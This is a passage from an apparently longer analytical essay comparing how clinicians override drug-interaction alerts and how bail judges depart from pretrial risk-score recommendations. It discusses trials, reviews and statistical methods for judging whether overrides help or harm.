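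The result is reassuring about those 43 cases, but 43 is a small sample for judging a rare harm. With no events in 43 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. In the later study, the rate after appropriate overrides was 2%. At that rate, a sample of 43 would show no events about 42% of the time. Twenty of the pairs involved a statin, the class that includes simvastatin, so any harm might have appeared only after the patient went home. The "contraindicated" label was also a poor guide to danger, since the hospital's old software would have blocked only 12 of the 73 combinations.

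The group's other studies also found more risk with inappropriate overrides, though with smaller numbers. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government health research agency, describes an earlier study in which reviewers found seven adverse drug events in a random sample drawn from more than 47,000 overrides. The events were more likely when the override was inappropriate. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose‑Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) examined warnings about high doses and found 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. Because 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate, the inappropriate ones accounted for only about a third of the events. Harm was therefore less concentrated in a few inappropriate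 overrides for dose warnings than for interaction warnings.

### The Philadelphia hard-stop trial

Researchers can learn more about the effect of heeding an alert by making some clinicians, chosen at random, much more likely to heed it. Strom and colleagues (2010) did this at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia, using alerts about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to suffer bleeding complications, and Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions shown to matter. Overriding an alert should therefore be more likely to harm patients here than with most other drug pairs.

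The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two groups. In one, the software blocked an order for either drug if the patient was already receiving the other, unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both. The researchers called this a nearly hard stop. The other group kept the hospitals' existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. According to Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, its ethics board at first rejected the study because the board thought the new alert was so obviously better that leaving any patients with the old arrangement would be unethical.

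The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the comparison group. No other change to alerts described so far had as large an effect. Clinicians still reordered the drug, through the inconvenient procedure or otherwise, after the other 83 hard-stop alerts.

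The trial began in August 2006, and the ethics board ended it in February 2007 because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Some of these delays happened because prescribers can easily stop a drug by accident when trying to get past the alert. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, the 2025 review by Bell and colleagues, describes the warfarin cases as inadvertent discontinuation. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients came to harm. The hospitals then abandoned the block. David Bates, who also worked on the Boston studies, wrote an editorial presenting the trial as a vivid example of unintended consequences, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

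The trial allows a rough estimate of one harm from heeding alerts. Clinicians in the hard-stop group dropped their orders after 111 of the 194 alerts. At the comparison group's rate they would have dropped about 26, or 85 fewer. Four patients had a delay, roughly one for every 21 extra orders dropped.

Whether this was a bad exchange depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled. The trial's main measure doesn't show this, because it covers only what clinicians did in the ten minutes after the alert. A doctor who reordered the drug after 15 minutes would have counted as a success. In the hard stop's favor, the four delays did no lasting damage, and bleeding from this combination can kill. But a delayed antibiotic can also kill a patient with a serious infection, and fewer than 200 alerts over six months are too few to show how often either would happen.

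At the time Penn Medicine announced the results, pharmacists called about orders for both drugs to discuss whether the prescription should change. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, and Strom said this was sometimes warranted, for instance in patients with HIV. A rule that no one could override would have denied those patients the combination.

### Better prescribing and uncertain benefit

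Other studies have compared care with and without interaction alerts. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, searched for such studies from 1990 to the end of 2024 and found only eight, seven of them randomised, with 43,413 patients in total.

The alerts changed prescribing modestly. The odds of the intended prescribing behaviour were about twice as high with alerts as without (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27). The odds of the adverse interactions that the alerts were meant to prevent were 14% lower with alerts, but this was not statistically significant (the interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher). Deaths were slightly more common with alerts, at 0.14% of patients against 0.07%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one study, patients left hospital three hours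 earlier with alerts, which Holbrook and colleagues thought might be irrelevant.

Bell and colleagues, by contrast, reported that 58 of their 69 studies (84.1%) found better prescribing, and concluded that hospitals should keep investing in alerts. Their review covers every kind of prescribing alert, including warnings about doses, laboratory results and drugs that the hospital prefers not to stock. They could isolate the effect of interaction alerts in ten studies, and only five of those found an improvement. Most of the 69 studies compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced alerts, so they could not separate the effect of the alerts from that of other changes at the time. Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies and in 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Bell and colleagues also warn that journals may be more likely to publish favourable results.

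The main difference is what the researchers measured. About 84% of the studies in the Bell review did not report what happened to patients. Eleven did, and seven of these found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. In one of the seven, a randomised trial by Bakker and colleagues (2024), interaction alerts tailored to intensive care reduced high-risk drug combinations and shortened stays in the unit. Few studies make harm to patients their main outcome. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, a review of primary and long-term care, lists only five.

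The Philadelphia trial shows how both reviews can be right. Bell and colleagues counted it as a success for prescribing because clinicians dropped the combination far more often. Because of the delays, they also counted it among the studies that found no benefit to patients.

An alert prevents an injury only if the clinician changes the order, the original order would have hurt the patient, and the substitute does not cause harm of its own. Many alerts flag orders that would not have hurt the patient. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts of 20 frequently overridden kinds, and reviewers found 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose kinds they expected to be poor, so the relevant share of all alerts may be higher. Where most alerts are irrelevant, persuading clinicians to obey more of them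 mainly changes harmless orders.

Judging by the intensive-care figures from Boston, it would be hard for a trial to detect a benefit from better alerts. About 3.7 of every 100 overridden interaction alerts led to a recorded event. Suppose better alerts persuade clinicians to drop 18 of every 100 orders they now place despite an alert, and that dropping an order always prevents the event. If clinicians choose the 18 without regard to danger, the event rate falls only from 3.7% to 3.0%, and a trial would need about 11,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they drop exactly the 18 that the pharmacists thought inappropriate, the rate falls to 1.6%, and the trial would need about 1,000 patients in each group.

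Those numbers cover only patients whose orders trigger an alert, and few orders do. In Philadelphia, 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs produced 342 alerts. A review of 43,413 patients can therefore miss a real benefit. Holbrook and colleagues report a wide interval for adverse interactions, which one would expect whether or not the alerts helped patients.

### Do overrides cause harm?

The trials in the Holbrook review test the effect of having alerts in places where clinicians override most of them, not the effect of overriding. If alerts bring little benefit, clinicians may be ignoring warnings that would have protected patients, or the interactions may seldom injure anyone. Overriding harms patients in the first case and rarely does in the second, but a comparison of hospitals with and without alerts cannot distinguish the two.

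The Boston studies support a mixture of the two. Their reviewers could identify, from the chart, a minority of overrides with several times the recorded risk of the others, which is hard to explain if the alerts carried no useful information. But that extra risk consists mostly of possible events and electrocardiogram readings, and part of it may come from how ill the patients already were. The evidence justifies a second review of the overrides most likely to be wrong, but not treating a high override rate as a count of injured patients or assuming that patients will be safer once the rate falls.

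A better test would leave the alerts in place and randomise what happens after an override. Hospitals could send a random half of overrides to a pharmacist for review, as Leuven does with its most severe alerts, and let the other half go through as usual. Researchers would count bleeds, dangerous heart rhythms and delayed treatments in both groups. Comparing the groups would measure how much harm the review prevents and whether it causes delays like those in Strom's trial.

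## Bail judges in Kentucky and New York City: which recommendations they set aside

Bail judges are also free to reject the advice they receive, and court records show how often they do. A drug alert warns against something the doctor was about to do, but the risk tools in Kentucky and New York City recommend release for most defendants. A judge who overrides one of these tools is therefore usually being stricter than its recommendation.

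### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case is heard, and on what terms. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, known as release on recognizance, or add conditions such as supervision. The judge can also set money bail, which keeps defendants in jail if they cannot pay, or order detention outright. The decision usually takes a few minutes.

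Eleven states use pretrial risk scores statewide, and 228 counties in other states also use them, according to Esthappan (2024) in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. A pretrial officer, who works for the court, checks the defendant's criminal record, usually interviews the defendant, and enters the answers into a form. The form's developers have already weighted each answer by comparing past defendants' records with what they did after release.

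Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky's tool was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, a prior misdemeanour conviction two, a prior felony conviction one, and the lack of a verified local address two. An officer converted totals of 0 to 5 into "low" risk, 6 to 13 into "moderate" and 14 or more into "high", then telephoned a judge and passed on only the level. A defendant with all four of these factors had 12 points out of a possible 24 and was rated moderate. Two more points for having missed court before would have raised the rating to high.

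A risk score becomes a recommendation only after someone decides how much risk is acceptable. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature, which wanted to shrink the jail population, recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. That covered 90% of cases, although judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants on those terms. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that setting the cutoff below 4 points instead of below 14 would have matched judges' existing practice. A Kentucky judge who overrode the recommendation may therefore have accepted the prediction but disagreed with the legislature's cutoff.

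New York City's tool scores defendants from 0 to 25 on seven factors, and a higher score means a better chance of attending every court date. Staff of the city's Criminal Justice Agency interview defendants and send the result to the judge, the prosecutor and the defence. The tool recommends release on recognizance, recommends against it, or advises the judge to consider all options. It recommends release for anyone who scores 19 or more, whatever the charge. For borderline scores, the designers set a stricter standard for violent felonies because they assumed judges would want one, even though people charged with violent felonies are more likely than others to return to court.

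### Kentucky's rise and relapse

The 2011 law required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. They could still set money bail for a low-risk defendant by giving the officer a reason over the phone, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Judges became more lenient at first, according to Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), as summarised by The Intercept (2020). In the months after the law changed, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, with larger increases among low- and moderate-risk defendants. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that rise had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding, a policy researcher in Kentucky, also described judges overriding the tool's findings.

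Ancker and colleagues looked for this pattern of an early peak and a decline among clinicians in New York and mostly did not find it. In Kentucky, repetition may not have caused the decline. Esthappan reads Stevenson's study as showing that judges used the tool less as official support for it waned. The state also replaced its checklist with a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in July 2013, so judges in 2016 were not ignoring quite the same advice as judges before the change. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who compared Kentucky with Virginia, concluded that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

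### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which one changed a judge's decision. Kentucky judges already received risk levels before the law, and the state calculated them the same way from March 2011 to June 2013. Albright used about 131,000 cases from that period to isolate the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction that judges could already see.

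The law made no recommendation for high-risk cases, so they served as the comparison. Judges treated them much as before. In low- and moderate-risk cases, the rate of lenient bail, meaning release without requiring money, rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%.

Two other changes could have inflated this figure. The same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright removed those offences from the data. The law also required judges to hear the risk level, which some may not have asked for before, so Albright looked at defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk.

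Before the law, defendants just below the line were 6.5 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, because they carried a milder label and fewer of them had felony convictions. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points, so the recommendation added at most 6.2 points. Using the line between low and moderate risk, Albright estimated that judges had consulted the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% puts the minimum at 4.6 points. Defendants just above the line got lenient bail 16% of the time, so the recommendation made lenient bail roughly 30% to 40% more common in these marginal cases.

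The same result appears among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could have learned little about them from the label "low risk", yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

These effects are large for a recommendation that judges could dismiss in two words, but judges still dismissed it in many cases, as the table shows. The third column is the earlier rate plus Albright's estimated rise. Those estimates include any effect of making judges hear the risk level.

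| Kentucky cases with a recommendation for lenient bail | Lenient bail before the law | Lenient bail after the law | Money bail despite the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | 60% | about 75% | about 25% |
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | about 46% | about 54% |
| Score of 13 | 18% | about 28% | about 72% |

Of every 100 defendants whom the law recommended for lenient bail, about 31 would have received it anyway, 15 received it because of the law, and 54 did not receive it. Counting all 46 agreements as the tool's effect would overstate it threefold, while counting the 54 overrides would make the tool look ineffective, even though it increased lenient bail by about half. The drift thesis could explain the 15, if judges followed the recommendation without weighing it, but not the 54.

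### Why a recommendation would move a judge who already knew the risk

Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. A judge who releases someone without bail looks mistaken if that person is arrested again or misses court. A judge who demands money avoids this risk if the defendant stays in jail, because nobody can find out whether the defendant would have missed court.

Let *m* be the chance of misconduct after release and *B* the blame it brings on the judge. Let *d* be the chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, and *J* the cost to the judge of having jailed someone. The judge demands money when

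*m* × *B* > *d* × *J*.

The rule is like the one for heeding a drug warning, except that the costs fall on the decision-maker's reputation instead of on a patient. Suppose that *B* is 10, *J* is 2 and *d* is 50%. The judge then demands money from anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10%. If an official recommendation lets the judge share the blame for a bad release, so that *B* falls to 5, the threshold rises to 20%. The judge then releases more people, even though the defendants and the predictions are the same.

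Albright gives supporting anecdotes. According to one press report, judges in New York City routinely told their courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over a low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

The data are consistent with this explanation, but also with others. Kentucky's judges may have complied because the legislature had made its wishes clear, or because they now had to give a reason for requiring money bail. Blame also does not easily explain why judges later went back to their earlier practices, as Stevenson found. If the recommendation protected judges from criticism in 2011, it should still have protected them in 2015. Judges may have learned that it protected them less than they had expected,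 but Albright's data end in mid-2013 and cannot show this.

### New York City, 2021 to 2023

The best recent figures on how often judges follow release advice come from *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), which compared the tool's recommendation with the judge's decision in 251,917 cases. It left out people whom police had released with a ticket to appear in court, because nobody interviews them.

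| Charge | Cases in which the tool recommended release on recognizance | Judge granted it when the tool recommended it | Judge granted it when the tool recommended against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 4% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 11% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 25% |

In felony cases, judges nearly always followed advice against release but often rejected advice in favour of it. In violent cases, they followed 96% of recommendations against release and rejected 70% of those in favour. The 96% partly reflects how strict judges were overall. They denied release on recognizance to three-quarters of all violent felony defendants, so they would have agreed with most negative recommendations even without seeing them.

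When the tool recommended release on recognizance in violent felony cases, judges instead ordered supervised release in 29% and set bail or ordered detention in 41%. Even for defendants with a perfect score of 25, of whom 96% could be expected to attend every court date, judges granted release on recognizance in only 39% of violent felony cases.

Across all charges, judges followed about 70% of the recommendations for release, because two-thirds of the cases were misdemeanours. This may explain why, in a 2019 national survey cited by Esthappan, 79% of judges said that their decisions always or often matched the recommendation. A judge who agrees in most misdemeanour cases can truthfully say this while rejecting most of the recommendations about violent felonies.

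Judges also granted a shrinking share of recommended releases in violent felony cases. The updated tool came into use a few months before the pandemic reached the city in March 2020. The share was 44% before the pandemic, 33% by the end of 2020 and 30% by 2023. This pattern resembles Kentucky's and may have a similar cause, but the pandemic and a new bail law, which both arrived in 2020, could also have contributed.

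Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had looked at the score. A judge who never looked at it but cared about warrants and past convictions would still often agree with it, because those facts are part of the score. Some of the departures in the table may also come from judges who had not looked at it. Kentucky's recommendations began on a known date, so Albright could show that some judges there responded to them.

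### The racial gap

Among defendants charged with a violent felony, New York's tool recommended release for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants, but judges did not release these groups at equal rates.

| Violent felony defendants recommended for release | Released on recognizance | Supervised release | Bail or detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| Hispanic | 32% | 29% | 39% |
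| White | 43% | 28% | 29% |

Goh and colleagues found a 17-point gap between Black and white defendants in release on recognizance and a 15-point gap in bail. After they adjusted for charge, criminal history, housing, borough and other characteristics, the gaps fell to 9 and 6 points. They attribute the difference to judges who gave too much weight to prior warrants, convictions and unstable housing, which the score had already counted. People with no current address were almost half as likely to have a release recommendation followed as people who had lived at the same address for a long time.

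Within the group recommended for release, scores ranged from 25 down to 19 or lower, and defendants with lower scores were less likely to attend court. A judge who was more cautious about someone with an old warrant was therefore responding to a real difference that the single recommendation did not show. The adjustment included the main components of the score but not the score itself, so it cannot separate reasonable caution from double counting. Judges' treatment of defendants with perfect scores is harder to defend, since they refused to release most of them without conditions.

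The remaining 9 points could reflect racial bias or facts missing from the data, which recorded broad charge types but not the specific charge. Goh and colleagues do not claim overt bias. But the tool treated the groups alike, so the disparity among people it recommended for release arose in the judges' decisions.

### Blame for releases, and none for needless detention

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban counties about how they used risk scores. They made up 44% of the judges who handled pretrial hearings there. He also interviewed 11 pretrial officers, along with prosecutors and public defenders, but used those interviews only as background.

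Many of the judges feared releasing someone who went on to hurt another person. One said of news stories about such cases, "that could have been any of us", and judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, about not appearing in it the next day. Judges in two of the four counties had to stand for re-election. Esthappan found no comparable way of holding judges to account for detaining people who would have returned to court.

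A bail judge risks blame mostly for releasing a defendant, so fear of blame favours following advice to detain and rejecting advice to release. New York's felony figures fit this pattern. Judges there were also least likely to follow release advice where a mistake would look worst. They granted 48% of recommended releases in violent felony cases involving assault and 11% in those involving firearms, although people charged with felony weapons offences are more likely than others to return to court.

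Judges who sincerely worry about guns would produce the same figures, so the figures don't prove that blame is the cause. Better evidence would come from a change that affects blame without affecting the defendant. Kentucky's recommendation was roughly such a change, and release rose. Esthappan and Albright both cite another, from a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. After police arrested a released local defendant for a violent crime, judges became harsher towards people unconnected to the crime. Blame would explain that reaction, though the crime may also have made judges overestimate the danger.

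### Aims that the tool does not measure

Judges sometimes override a score because they think it leaves out important facts or gives others the wrong weight, rather than to protect themselves. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Garcia, told him that she disregarded low scores when the case involved a weapon, a victim or a juvenile record, none of which her county's tool counted. Months later he watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing the defendant's low score. She ordered detention because the man had carried a gun with an extended magazine. She also disregarded high scores, which a judge concerned only with avoiding blame would have followed. One was for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, and it reflected a long criminal record. Another judge worried that scores gave too much weight to unemployment and unfinished schooling.

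The gun is an example of private information. Whether it should matter depends on what the court is deciding. New York's tool predicts court attendance because state law directs judges to secure the defendant's return and does not let them set bail for public safety. The statute also lists factors that judges must consider, and in 2022 the legislature extended two of them, a history of firearm use and an allegation of serious harm, to all cases. A New York judge who detains someone over a gun may therefore be weighing a factor the statute requires while stretching the purpose it allows. But the 2022 change explains little of the firearm figures, because judges had followed only 14% of the release recommendations in firearm cases in 2021.

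New York City judges working under the same law and with the same tool behaved very differently, and neither blame nor unmeasured aims explains why. In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed a recommendation for release 72% of the time in the Bronx and 39% to 43% of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Bronx judges also released a third of the nonviolent felony defendants whom the tool had recommended against releasing, compared with fewer than one in ten elsewhere. Goh and colleagues point out that each borough has its own district attorney and that older research found judges strongly influenced by prosecutors' requests, but they could not test this explanation with their data. *Judging Risk* also describes judges' use of risk scores in Virginia sentencing as highly variable and their attitudes as divided.

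### Citing the score when it helps

Esthappan argues that judges mention scores selectively, to justify severe decisions they would have reached anyway. He spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of the four counties, where most began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score didn't support their decision, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

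His interviews also include the reverse case, in which a judge he calls Hall admitted using the score to justify release when a victim wanted the defendant locked up. Here the protection from blame that Albright describes worked in the defendant's favour. Judges may therefore cite the score selectively to support whichever decision they find hardest to defend, and 27 interviews are too few to show how often that is the more severe one.

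The same judges sometimes relied on the score without checking it. One said that he looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed, but that the score was most useful when he had rushed into court unprepared, with no time to read the file. Another found very high and very low scores informative and ignored those in the middle. A third trusted the tool for defendants he already meant to release on recognizance and otherwise treated it like the lines on a road, which a driver sometimes has to cross.

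A judge may cite the score after ignoring it, or rely on it without mentioning it, so remarks in court are weak evidence of what decided the case. The reasons that doctors select from a menu to get past a drug alert are weak evidence in the same way. Researchers have separately followed what released defendants go on to do, to test whether judges who depart from the score predict better than it does.

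## Whether judges who depart from a risk score do better than it

The best argument for letting judges override a risk score is that they have information the score lacks, such as threats the defendant has made against a witness or signs of mental illness. If they use this information well, judge and algorithm together should do better than the algorithm alone. If they misread it, the court will release riskier people and jail safer ones than if the judge had followed the score.

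### Outcomes that courts never see

When a judge releases someone against a risk score's advice, court records show whether that person later missed court or was arrested again. But when a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved, so researchers can answer only half of the question from these records. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision being studied determines which outcomes researchers can see.

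Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), using 37,855 bail decisions that 62 judges made in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only for people with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants. The researchers counted defendants as released if they went free at any point before trial, including by paying bail, and as detained if they stayed in jail, even if only because they could not pay.

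Judges overrode 54% of the tool's recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release. The tool recommended release far more often, so judges detained more people against its advice (3,784) than they released against it (3,142).

Of the people released against the tool's advice, 29% missed court or were rearrested before their case ended, compared with 14% of those it had recommended for release. The score therefore carries information about risk. The comparison doesn't show that the judges were wrong, since they may have thought a 29% risk worth taking, and it leaves out everyone who stayed in jail. Depending on how the detained people would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 98%, if none of them would have offended or missed court, to zero, if all of them would have.

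### Comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

The city's court runs day and night, with judges working in shifts. Cases from the same time and place of arrest were assigned to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate what the detained people would have done if released.

Suppose each judge sees 100 defendants, and the algorithm gives 80 of them a low score and recommends releasing them. Judge A releases 70 of the 80 low scorers and 10 of the 20 high scorers, so 80 people go free. Seven of the 70 and five of the 10 commit misconduct, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. Judge A's misconduct rate is therefore 12 out of 80, or 15%.

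The algorithm would have released the 80 low scorers. We know the outcomes for the 70 whom Judge A also released, but not for the other ten, so the algorithm's total could be anywhere from 7 to 17.

The first step is to estimate the missing outcomes from other judges' decisions. Judge B, who sees a similar 100 people, releases 75 of the 80 low scorers, and eight of them commit misconduct. The misconduct rate among released low scorers is thus 10% when a judge releases 70 and 10.7% when a judge releases 75. A straight line through these points reaches 11.3% at 80, or about nine people. Seven of the 70 low scorers Judge A releases commit misconduct, so about two of the ten Judge A jails would have done so too.

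Angelova and colleagues then drew a line like this through the results of all 62 judges for each of a series of cutoffs on the risk score. This gave them the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at any release rate from about 70% to 100%.

The third step is to compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Judge A released 80 people, so the algorithm also releases 80.

| Invented defendants | Number | Misconduct if released | Judge A | Algorithm |
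|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, Judge A released them | 70 | 7 (observed) | Releases | Releases |
| Low score, Judge A jailed them | 10 | 2 (estimated) | Jails | Releases |
| High score, Judge A released them | 10 | 5 (observed) | Releases | Jails |
| High score, Judge A jailed them | 10 | Unknown, and not needed | Jails | Jails |
| Misconduct among the 80 released | | | 12 | 9 |

Judge A released ten high scorers in place of ten low scorers, which led to three more cases of misconduct. A judge with useful private information would have chosen better. If only one of the ten high scorers had committed misconduct, Judge A's total would have been eight, and the overrides would have done better than the algorithm.

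Holding the release rate fixed separates a judge's caution from the judge's skill. Suppose Judge C releases only the 70 people with the lowest scores. That overrides ten recommendations to release, but an algorithm with a stricter cutoff would have released the same 70 people, so the method counts this as a tie. Many of the Kentucky overrides may have been like this.

The method depends on the straight lines. It would be unreliable if every judge had jailed many low scorers, because the lines would then have to extend far beyond the data. In this city many judges released nearly all low scorers, so the lines only had to extend a short way.

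### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release while keeping the judges' release rates. After allowing for luck in small caseloads, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 points). They estimated that this led to about 300 extra incidents of misconduct a year.

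They also compared the judges with a rule that releases people at random, which would produce the average misconduct rate of all defendants, estimated at 14.7%. The people the judges released had a rate of 15.9%, which implies that those kept in jail were safer on average. By this measure, 69% of the judges did worse than random release.

The comparison with random choice is much less secure than the comparison with the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 points. The share of judges who did worse than random choice fell to 41% when the researchers left out an adjustment for the time of the shift and to 20% when they counted only missed court dates, but it rose to 92% when they let the lines curve. The share who did worse than the algorithm stayed between 74% and 98% in all their checks.

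Angelova and colleagues conclude that the city could release everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, and still have a lower misconduct rate. The rate among released people would be lower, but the total number of incidents would probably rise. With 83% of defendants released and 15.9% of those committing misconduct, there are about 13 incidents per 100 defendants, and there would be nearly 15 if the city released all 100.

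### What the better judges did differently

An estimated 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. Individual judges' results were too noisy to show with confidence which ones these were, so Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into a low-skill group, who had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and a high-skill group of everyone else. The high-skill judges handled about a fifth of the cases. Their misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points higher. A judge's results in the first half of the period helped to predict those in the second half, so the difference was not just luck.

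The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at the same levels of risk, and gave similar weight to the facts that went into the score. They differed in how they treated facts that were not part of the score.

Each judge received a written report with details that the tool ignored, such as the defendant's address and phone number. Low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address than someone similar with a local one, and high-skill judges were 3 points less likely. An out-of-state address did not strongly predict misconduct. Low-skill judges were also more lenient towards people with a violent charge against an adult or an aggravating factor on the report, such as a perceived threat to others, both of which predicted misconduct.

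The better judges were also 10 percentage points less likely to demand money bail, 13 points more likely to order supervision, and 9 points more likely to impose conditions such as drug or alcohol treatment. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

In the same study, judges became harsher after police arrested a released defendant for a violent crime. The change came mainly from low-skill judges, who became 5.6 points less likely to release other defendants over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges barely changed. The evidence for a difference between the two groups was borderline (p = 0.064). Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

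Few of the judges' personal characteristics predicted skill. Experience, a law degree and party made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the other characteristics.

Angelova and colleagues think that the better judges succeeded by using private information well, but their own figures are consistent with another explanation. A model that predicted the better judges' decisions from everything in the scoring data and the written reports did about as well as the algorithm, so the recorded information explained almost none of the 1.5-point advantage. But the judges had little other information to use. They generally made up their minds from the report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes and that the prosecutor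 almost never attended. Treatment and supervision may have reduced misconduct directly, in which case part of the better judges' advantage came from how they managed the people they released, and not only from whom they chose to release.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Angelova and colleagues could not show what the judges would have done without the algorithm, because every judge saw its advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) could show this because it used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

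At a first hearing in Dane County, the judge either releases the defendant on recognizance, known locally as a signature bond, or requires cash bail. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that Kentucky adopted in 2013. It scores the risk of missing court, of a new crime and of a new violent crime, and a local formula uses the scores to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The trial randomized, case by case, whether the judge received the scores and the recommendation. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case, so they knew how often judges' decisions matched it even when the judges hadn't received it. Their interim data covered 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

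The table sets the override rates beside those from the mid-Atlantic city. The Dane County percentages follow from the trial's counts.

| | Judge was more lenient than a strict recommendation | Judge was stricter than a lenient recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city, judges saw the advice | 54% | 12% |
| Dane County, judge saw the advice | 48% | 11% |
| Dane County, judge did not see the advice | 57% | 15% |

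Overall, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 76% after seeing it, so the advice changed few decisions. The judge also required cash bail about equally often in both groups, in 25% and 26% of cases.

To find out whether the advice improved decisions, the researchers had to consider two kinds of error. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct, or require cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Only the first kind appears in the records, but randomisation makes it possible to compare the second kind between the groups without counting it.

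Suppose 75 of every 100 defendants would behave well on a signature bond. Random assignment makes this number about the same in both groups. If 60 of these well-behaved defendants get a signature bond in the first group and 62 in the second, the judge needlessly required cash bail from 15 people in the first group and 13 in the second. The difference is 2, and it would still be 2 if the true number were 80.

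Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in either kind of error for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. They also found no sign that the judge had become better at picking which recommendations to override.

No group in the trial had the algorithm decide alone, but the researchers could calculate a range for how well it would have done. Where the algorithm and the judge agreed, they made the same errors. Where the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the records show what happened. The outcome of following the algorithm was unknown only where it recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash, which was less than 10% of cases in each group.

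The algorithm alone would have needlessly required cash bail from more people than the judge did, without clearly preventing more misconduct. Llama 3, a 2024 language model that the researchers gave the same facts, was also harsher than the judge. The researchers found that a judge would do well to follow the assessment only in extreme cases, with a warning of violence and high scores on the other two risks. A rule to follow the advice in just those cases would have reduced errors very little.

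### Why the two studies disagree

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than an algorithm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that an algorithm did worse than a judge. The results differ mainly because they used different cutoffs for the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm exactly as lenient as each judge and then checked which had picked the right people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Dane County's recommendations as designed, which called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, whereas the judge required it in 25%.

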